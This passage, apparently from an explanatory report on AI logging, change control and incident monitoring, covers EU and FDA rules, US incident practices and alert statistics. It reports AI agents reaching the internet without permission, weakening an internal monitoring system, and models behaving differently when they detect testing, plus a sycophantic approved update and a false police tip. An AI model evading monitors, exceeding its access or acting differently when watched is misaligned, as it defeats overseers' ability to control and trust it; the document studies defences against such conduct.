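A conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's definition of a substantial modification, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers changes made after a system goes on the market or into service. Such a change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

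Consider four changes to the ranking program:

- The provider corrects a typo in the prompt. This was unplanned, but it presumably doesn't affect compliance, so it isn't substantial.
- The provider retrains the model every three months, as it described in its assessment. This was planned, so it isn't substantial.
- An engineer turns off the logging to save money. This was unplanned, and it affects compliance because logging is one of the requirements. It is probably substantial.
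- The shop starts using the program to choose which staff to dismiss. If the provider assessed it only for hiring, this changes its purpose and is probably substantial.

Comparing digests would reveal the first three changes, provided the baseline includes the logging settings. It wouldn't reveal the fourth, because the shop could put the same files to a new use. It also can't distinguish the typo from a more serious edit, since the definition depends on how a change affects compliance. After the monitoring program finds a change, someone has to assess that effect, perhaps by rerunning tests.

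The definition exempts planned changes but doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A provider might write only that it "will improve the model from time to time" and then argue that it had foreseen every later version.

### Approving medical-device changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, expects a much more specific plan. Manufacturers generally need new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has exempted changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has authorised. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device, and the FDA reviews the two together.

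The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. Like the December 2024 edition, it recommends a plan with three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- **The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, including the results it must achieve.
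- **The impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) warn in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that departing from an authorised plan can make a device "adulterated" or "misbranded", legal terms for products that break the rules. Most changes to the plan itself need a new submission.

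#### Retraining a patient monitor

One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that uses a patient's electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood oxygen readings to detect the onset of instability and sound an alarm, as Healthcare Dive reports. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Brown and Szewczyk explain that a plan can cover such retraining but not a new predictive claim.

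To see how the tests could work, suppose that the authorised software detects 95% of emergencies. The plan allows a retrained model if it produces fewer false alarms and if the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it detects at least 93% of emergencies. An approximate lower limit for the detection rate is:

lower limit = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share of test emergencies that the model detected and *n* is the number of emergencies in the test. If the retrained model detects 945 of 1,000, the lower limit is 93.3% and the model passes. If it detects 189 of 200, the share is still 94.5%, but the lower limit is only 91.8% and the model fails. The plan therefore has to specify the size of the test as well as the pass mark.

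It should also account for repeated attempts. A model whose true detection rate for emergencies is 93% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trained 20 such models and tested each on new data, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. A reviewer who saw only the successful test report couldn't tell that other models had failed, so the manufacturer should record the failures too.

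With a plan like this, an auditor can use records to check whether a change was approved. The auditor takes the digest of the model on a hospital's monitor and looks for a test report on that exact file. The report should name a change on the authorised list and show that the manufacturer followed the protocol and met every criterion.

| What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|
| A retrained model with a report showing that it passed every test | The plan covers it; the manufacturer documents it and needs no new submission |
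| A retrained model that narrowly missed the detection criterion | The plan doesn't cover it, even though retraining is on the list |
| Software that now predicts emergencies hours in advance | The plan doesn't cover it; it will usually need a new submission |
| A model file that matches no test report | Unapproved unless the manufacturer can produce the missing evidence |

The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the new model is safe, because the FDA made that judgement when it accepted the list and the tests. If the tests omitted an important risk, a harmful model could still pass, just as the sycophantic GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's review. The FDA partly guards against such gaps by asking for monitoring after release and criteria for reverting to the previous version.

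The impact assessment has to cover the planned changes both individually and in combination, which partly addresses the weakness Srivastava conceded in rules for separate patches.

Plans can also allow updates that install automatically or differ between hospitals. If 300 hospitals each had a locally adapted model, there could be 300 approved digests, and a model approved for one hospital would be an unapproved change in another. The monitoring program would need a separate baseline for each site, and every automatic update would have to produce its own test report.

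Few devices had such plans before the FDA finalised its guidance. Carvalho and colleagues (2025) report that 15 of the 1,016 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024 had one.

The shop could use the same structure without a regulator. Its plan might permit new wording in the refund instructions if the assistant passes 500 fixed tests, and require a manager's fresh approval for any increase in the refund limit. An edit with no matching test report would be unapproved, even if it looked sensible.

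### US practices for AI incidents

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their operators' controls. They concern "super intelligence", which is now the US government's official term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers.

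The National Law Review reports that these organisations should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which an investigator could reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning. Agents should not be able to interfere with the logs or the monitors. To check whether the logs are complete enough for this, an operator could give the log of an old session to an engineer who wasn't involved, ask them to describe each step, and compare their account with a separate record.

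The practices also call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Without such a policy, if a monitor failed at 02:00 and nobody noticed until 06:00, the agents could work unobserved for four hours. If the monitor sent a heartbeat every minute and the system paused the agents after three missed heartbeats, they would run unobserved for only about three minutes.

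An automatic pause is easier to accept in a training run than in a service that people depend on. If the shop's assistant stopped whenever its monitor failed, an unreliable monitor would cause frequent outages, and an attacker could shut down the assistant by disabling the monitor. The shop might instead let the assistant keep answering questions while the monitor is down, but send all refunds to staff.

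Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should check that the monitors, logging and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. A replay works like a probe event, but it tests only one sequence of actions, so operators would also want to try variations.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices don't address the organisations that agents attack. These organisations often keep logs for 90 days. The article says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, which would leave six days to save the oldest relevant entries in a 90-day log. Google took about four months to confirm another breach, by which time such a log would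 no longer contain the oldest relevant entries. Mitiga sells services in this area, but these delays support keeping security logs for longer than 90 days.

### Planned log guidance and a draft standard

In November 2026, NIST published a report on a May workshop about AI incidents that had more than 400 participants. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how logging and monitoring should change for AI. The work could lead to updates or additional resources for SP 800-92, NIST's guidance on managing logs. These would cover events in a model's life cycle, telemetry, the origins of models and data, and evidence for investigations. NIST has set no deadlines, and it still has to resolve how to handle sensitive information that may appear in the prompts and outputs an investigator needs.

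An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. The standards bodies ISO and IEC put a draft to a vote that ended on February 10, 2026, according to the cover of *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on June 5 that the standard had reached the final draft stage. The German standards body DIN refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its page for the planned German edition, *Artificial intelligence*. This suggests publication in 2026, but the page still labels the European version a final draft.

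VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), which describes the draft that went to the vote, calls for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Error entries should include the time, the component involved, the severity, the failed operation, any retries and the steps towards recovery. Operators should store logs long term only when legal or regulatory purposes require it, and should control who can read, write or delete them.

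The draft doesn't impose a fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and produce logs that a program can't easily compare. VDE's summary also includes no test of completeness and doesn't list configuration changes as a separate reason to log. A raised refund limit might count as a human intervention, but an operator who wants to be sure it's recorded should list it explicitly.

The standard wouldn't by itself establish compliance with the AI Act. Smith explains that European "harmonised" standards do, because a provider who follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The relevant one, prEN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and was also unfinished in June.

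### How the requirements compare

| | Who is bound | What to record | How long to keep it | Whether anyone tests completeness | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring | Articles 19 and 26 govern this | Article 12 requires no test | A substantial modification |
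| FDA change control plan | Manufacturers with an authorised plan | Each change, with its tests and results | Quality-system rules govern this | The tests concern device changes, not logs | A significant change outside the plan, or a departure from its protocol |
| October 2026 US practices | Nobody; they are voluntary | Agents' actions, tool calls and reasoning | As long as an investigation needs it | Operators check that logging works before a restart | A restart after an incident |
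| NIST's plans for log guidance | Nobody | Possibly model life-cycle events, telemetry, origins and evidence | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | Operation, monitoring, human interventions and errors | As long as legal or regulatory purposes require | VDE's summary lists no test | VDE's summary lists none |

Where the law sets no completeness target, a customer can ask for one in a contract. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notices and commitments to provide evidence, because suppliers often control the records that an investigation needs. The shop could require its model supplier to name the exact model version in every response, give 30 days' notice before changing it, and keep request records for 180 days. It could also ask for the results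 of monthly probe tests, including the number of probes sent and the kinds of event they covered, because a promise of "complete logs" alone would be hard to enforce.

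## What can telemetry not show?

If the shop's supplier kept all of these promises, every event reached the log and every digest matched the baseline, the shop would know it was running the configuration it had approved. It still wouldn't know whether that configuration was safe, whether anyone would act on a warning in time, or what its staff were typing into chatbots on their own phones.

### When an approved configuration does harm

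A system that matches its baseline can still be unsafe if the tests of that baseline missed a problem. OpenAI had approved its sycophantic GPT-4o update, so the update would have passed a comparison of digests. An unchanged system can also start to fail because people use it differently.

Suppose the shop's assistant passed 500 tests on questions about orders and returns. By the formula used earlier for probe events, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.6%. Then, after a news story about battery fires, customers start asking whether it is safe to charge a swollen battery, and these questions make up 4% of all messages. No setting has changed, so there is no configuration event, but none of the 500 tests covered such questions. If the shop knows nothing about how the assistant answers them, the failure rate across all messages could be as high as 0.96 × 0.6% + 4%, or about 4.6%.

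Telemetry can reveal that the new questions exist. A program can sort live messages by topic and list the topics that the tests don't cover, so the shop can write tests for them. If 300 test questions about batteries all get safe answers, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe answers is 1% for that topic and falls to about 0.62% for all messages. (Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.) The new tests provide the evidence that the answers are safe, but without telemetry the shop might not have known to run them. Rao and colleagues cite research that supports this kind of loop, in which operators compare results from before and after deployment.

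Live data also matter because some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently in service. An operator can make test prompts look like ordinary traffic, but this doesn't rule out deception. A model might also change its behaviour in service if it recognised that it was being monitored.

Operating metrics can look normal while an AI assistant gives dangerous advice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop discussed how monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss changes in a model's behaviour. Such monitoring may also miss prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in text that the model reads. One of the participants' priorities was telemetry on the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

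The workshop also discussed how AI incidents are hard to reproduce because the same input can produce different outputs. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer to a question 2% of the time, an engineer who repeats the question 20 times has only a 33% chance of seeing it. About 150 repeats would raise the chance to 95%. A few safe answers don't show that the report was wrong, so the operator should save the complete input, settings and output of a reported failure.

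Many companies seem to know that they can't reliably detect invented answers. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* reports a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. Of the respondents, 85% called it important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it. Splunk has an interest in finding such a gap. The 58% may also be too high, because respondents were judging their own ability.

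### Why most alerts about rare changes are false

Suppose a large operator makes 10,000 changes to its systems in a month, and 5 of them are unapproved. A detector that looks for unusual changes catches 95% of the unapproved ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it produces 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 true alerts and 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95 false ones, so only about one alert in 22 is true.

Making the detector more sensitive hardly changes this, because there are so few unapproved changes to find. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more.

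| Share of unapproved changes caught | Share of approved changes flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 4.75 | 10 | 32% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 4.75 | 1 | 83% |

A detector that flags unusual-looking changes will struggle to reach the lower rows, because many approved changes also look unusual. Matching each new digest to an approval record doesn't depend on how unusual the change looks, so an approved change raises an alarm only if something is wrong with its record.

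Suppose 10 of the 9,995 approved changes have such a fault, perhaps because someone filed the approval late or mistyped the digest. Exact matching flags those 10 and all 5 unapproved changes, so 5 of the 15 alerts are real. If an engineer needs 20 minutes for each alert, the monthly work falls from 35 hours to 5. The operator can reduce it further by having the release program copy the digest of the tested file into the approval. If that leaves one faulty record a month, 5 of the 6 alerts are real.

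These gains depend on narrow approvals, since a broad one would also cover edits that nobody had reviewed.

Exact matching also can't be used to check a model's answers, because there is no approval record for each one. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations contains serious misbehaviour, and a monitor with the original error rates checks a million of them. It flags 95 of the 100 bad conversations along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. Reviewing every alert at three minutes each would take about 500 hours.

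In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that computer security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and cite a burnout rate of 71%. They expect AI alerts to need more expertise as well. When a bank's agent rejects a new client, for example, a reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

The operator can rank alerts by potential harm. If the shop first reviewed flagged conversations in which money moved, it might have 200 to read instead of 10,000. It would then review bad advice about batteries later, so it would need another rule for safety questions. A second check that uses different evidence also helps, but running a similar monitor again may not, because an odd but harmless conversation is likely to be flagged both times.

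### Warnings that don't lead to action

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach gives the dates of several warnings, which show that an accurate alert can fail to prevent harm.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment | Staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that stopping the run was not required |
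| July 5 | Monitoring raised another alert | Staff took the affected service offline and added restrictions; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | The breach of Hugging Face | None at the time |
| July 19 | A further alert | Staff investigated, stopped the evaluations and, on July 20, found the likely link to the breach |

The first alert in the table came two weeks before the breach. Staff recognized that the alert was real and correctly identified its source, but still advised that the run could continue, so a more accurate detector would probably not have changed the outcome. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that an internal team had already seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before June 27. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate the significance of how the agents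 were communicating with one another.

OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI wrote "could" rather than "should" and argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the problem.

Under OpenAI's new procedures, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The June 27 alert was real, so a similar one should now lead to a pause if the system classes it as severe. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

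Pausing by default wastes a lot of time when most alerts are false. If each false alert stopped work for 30 minutes, the 100 in the earlier example would take up 50 hours a month, and the 10 from exact matching would take up 5. An operator who wants a strict pause rule has to reduce false alerts first, or staff will soon look for ways to bypass the rule.

A later incident suggests that quick detection is not enough, even after a company has tightened its rules. On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training environments reached an outside chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after the review had begun.

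OpenAI also found that its monitors had not assigned the expected severity to every similar case. Some alerts were misread because, when an agent did not find what it was looking for, this was taken to mean that it had not reached the outside service. A rule that applies only to severe alerts works only if severity is classified correctly. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for intervening.

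Drills can measure this part of the process. The shop could trigger a test alert at 3 a.m. and time how long someone takes to suspend refunds. The voluntary US practices of October 2026 recommend drills, severity scoring and mechanisms for stopping agents quickly, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also define a "near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. Near-misses are probably more common than incidents, so reviewing them gives an operator more chances to discover that staff are ignoring alerts.

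Someone also needs the authority to act. In Splunk's survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation hadn't decided which team is responsible for a misbehaving agent.

Srikumar and Nguyen consider the objection that operators should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. A refund limit enforced by the payment service works whether or not anyone reads an alert. They answer that restrictions prevent only the failures somebody predicted, while monitoring can reveal others. This seems right, though for a predictable harm the restriction should come first. Telemetry can then confirm that the restriction is still in force.

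### Keeping records out of the system's reach

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its AI agents had weakened an internal monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

An agent that writes software or manages servers may need permissions that also let it affect logs and alerts. The best remedy is to have other systems record what the agent does and keep those records where it can't access them. The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of Mitiga, advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim and to rely on logs from the systems it acts on.

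At the shop, the payment service would write its own entry for each refund and store it in an account that the assistant can't log into. If the assistant's log left out a refund, comparing it with the payment service's entries would reveal the omission. The shop's identity provider, the service that issues and checks credentials, would also record each use of the assistant's credentials. The article criticises the October practices for leaving the identity provider out of their list of places to monitor. Its records are useful only if each agent has its own credentials, because a log of a shared account can't show which agent acted.

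Four rules would make the separation harder to bypass:

- The assistant can add entries to the outside log but can't read, change or delete them.
- Different people administer the assistant and the log.
- A person must approve any change to a monitor or its alerts, and the baseline includes the monitor's own digest.
- A program outside the assistant's control raises an alarm when expected entries stop arriving.

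The last rule matters because an outside log, like a tamper-evident one, can't store an entry that nobody sent.

Some events also have no second system to record them. When the assistant gives bad advice, for example, no payment service or identity provider is involved. The software that delivers its messages can still save each one exactly as the customer received it, and the software that runs the model can save an exact copy of the reasoning text, so neither record depends on the agent's own summary. But an exact copy of the reasoning text doesn't establish that the model described its reasons honestly.

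Operators can test whether the separation works. According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices recommend having both people and AI systems attack the monitors, and placing "canaries" in the agents' environment. A canary could be a password that no legitimate task uses, so any attempt to use it suggests that an agent has gone outside its bounds. Such an alarm should very rarely be false, which makes it suitable for stopping an agent automatically, but it cannot detect misbehavior by an agent that never touches the canary.

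### What happens outside the organisation

An operator can record events only on systems it controls. For other systems, it depends on someone else agreeing to record events there. The shop can only test for the effects of changes inside its supplier's service and may never learn what caused them. The supplier can't see everything either. Rao and colleagues cite research that found developers don't know how people use their models unless the companies that deploy the models monitor that use and share the information.

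Contracts can close part of the gap. Their terms could start from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper that recommends that developers and deployers keep information such as activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent uses, and give it to investigators on request. Governments can impose similar duties through procurement. A May 2026 memorandum on security logging from the US Office of Management and Budget covers systems that third parties operate for federal agencies, according to PubKGroup.

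A supplier may be legally unable to hand over complete logs. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs can contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and suppliers may have promised their business customers privacy. Configuration events are easier to share, because they rarely contain anything about a customer. The shop's contract could therefore extend its notice of model changes to cover changes to the filters and default settings.

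The shop should also use the logs it already has. When a supplier hosts an agent, the supplier keeps the step-by-step record of its work, but the shop still has logs from its own accounts, databases and payment service. If an agent that normally reads 200 customer records a day suddenly reads 20,000, the shop could see the jump in those logs even if the supplier reported nothing.

**Open-weight copies** are harder to monitor. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, retrain it or remove its safeguards. The publisher receives no telemetry from these copies unless the people running them choose to send it. Workshop attendees warned that people can retrain models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations aren't monitoring for this. Watermarking the model's output doesn't solve the problem, because hostile users can easily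 remove watermarks from AI-generated text, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

The publisher therefore has to do more of its safety work before release, including testing what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. After release, it can collect incident reports and search public sites for modified copies, but it can't calculate what share of copies it has found.

Employees who have an approved AI tool may still use personal accounts for some questions, and the organisation's logs don't cover these **unlisted services**. One attendee at the NIST workshops described the problem as not knowing who is using which systems, including on personal devices. Suppose the shop logs all 8,000 requests that staff send to the approved assistant in a month, while staff send another 2,000 to personal accounts. The log covers only 80% of staff's AI use, and the shop can't calculate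 that figure because it has no record of the other 2,000 requests.

Firewall and expense records can reveal some of this activity, but not an employee who photographs a customer's letter and uploads it over a mobile connection. An anonymous survey asking staff which services they use, and why, may produce a better estimate. If the approved tool is slow or lacks a feature, improving it could bring more requests into the log than an easily evaded ban on other services.

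### What full logging costs

Recording more events would reduce several of these gaps, but it costs money. In Splunk's survey, 57% of organisations spent more on observability, the tools for understanding a system from its telemetry, than on the infrastructure they were monitoring. Half had received a surprise telemetry bill that year. The exact percentages are uncertain because Splunk sells these tools and people with expensive bills may have been more willing to answer.

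The US government's experience is stronger evidence that blanket retention can fail. In 2021, after the SolarWinds hack, OMB introduced demanding rules for federal agencies' security logs, as Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) recounts. In the replacement memorandum, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), OMB concedes that keeping vast quantities of logs without clear utility was "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective" for most agencies. Agencies now set priorities by risk and, according to PubKGroup, must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve.

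The two periods make sense because searchable storage costs more than an archive. Suppose the large operator from the earlier example has a million conversations a month, each taking up 50 KB with all its documents and tool calls. That is 50 GB a month, or 600 GB a year. At invented monthly prices of £1 per gigabyte for searchable storage and £0.02 for an archive, keeping the whole year searchable costs £600 a month. Moving the older half to the archive reduces this to £306.

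The same operator's 10,000 change records, at 2 KB each, take up 20 MB a month, 2,500 times less than the conversations. Cost is therefore a poor reason for not logging configuration events, but it is a serious constraint on storing conversations and having another model read them.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend checking risky uses more closely than harmless ones. An agent that summarises meetings needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. The level of monitoring can also vary within a single service. Anthropic cut the extra computation required by its classifiers, programs that detect policy violations, from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a full analysis only on what the light check flags. However, any violation the light check misses never reaches the full analysis. If the light check catches 90% of violations and the full analysis catches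 95% of those, together they catch 85.5% of all violations.

In its August 2026 guidance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency judges logs by whether an organisation can use them to catch an attack and reconstruct it afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. To decide which records are worth the money, the shop could apply this test to an old incident by deleting one kind of entry from a copy of the log and checking whether an engineer can still work out what happened. Entries that make no difference in several such trials could be kept for less time, though a new kind of incident might need them.

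#### Privacy and retention

Conversation logs can expose customers' health, finances and relationships. Removing names doesn't always protect customers, because the time and details of an activity can still identify someone. Software that removes personal details is also unreliable. Rao and colleagues cite an analysis of chatbot conversations in which detectors for personal information mostly missed the sensitive content of sexually explicit chats.

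Publishing or reviewing only totals protects people better. A report that 3% of conversations concerned debt reveals little about any one customer, but an investigator can't use it to find out what the assistant told a particular person. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared log format to specify from the start what operators record, who can read it and how long they keep it. For example, the shop could store names separately from conversations and require two people to approve any request to combine them.

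Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026), a legal commentary on OMB's memorandum, argues that logging creates knowledge, which in turn creates legal duties. A company with a record of a warning may find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer fewer logs, which is one argument for making the most important records compulsory.

Deleting records sooner protects privacy, but it means some investigations will fail. OpenAI identified its agent's June 18 access to an Australian health services portal on August 11, 54 days later. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. If conversations were kept for only 30 days, they would have been deleted before either incident was discovered.

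A reasonable schedule for the shop would treat records differently according to their size and sensitivity:

| Record | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration events and approvals | Several years | They are small and contain little customer data |
| Refunds and other tool calls | 12 months | Disputes can arise late |
| Full conversations | 90 days, with restricted access | They are large and sensitive |
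| Conversations linked to an alert or complaint | Until the investigation ends | Investigators need the exact text |

These periods are examples, and local law may require different ones. A 90-day retention period would have covered the 54-day and 72-day delays, but not the four months that Google took to confirm its breach. A six-month period would cover that case too, but would mean holding twice as many customer conversations at any time.
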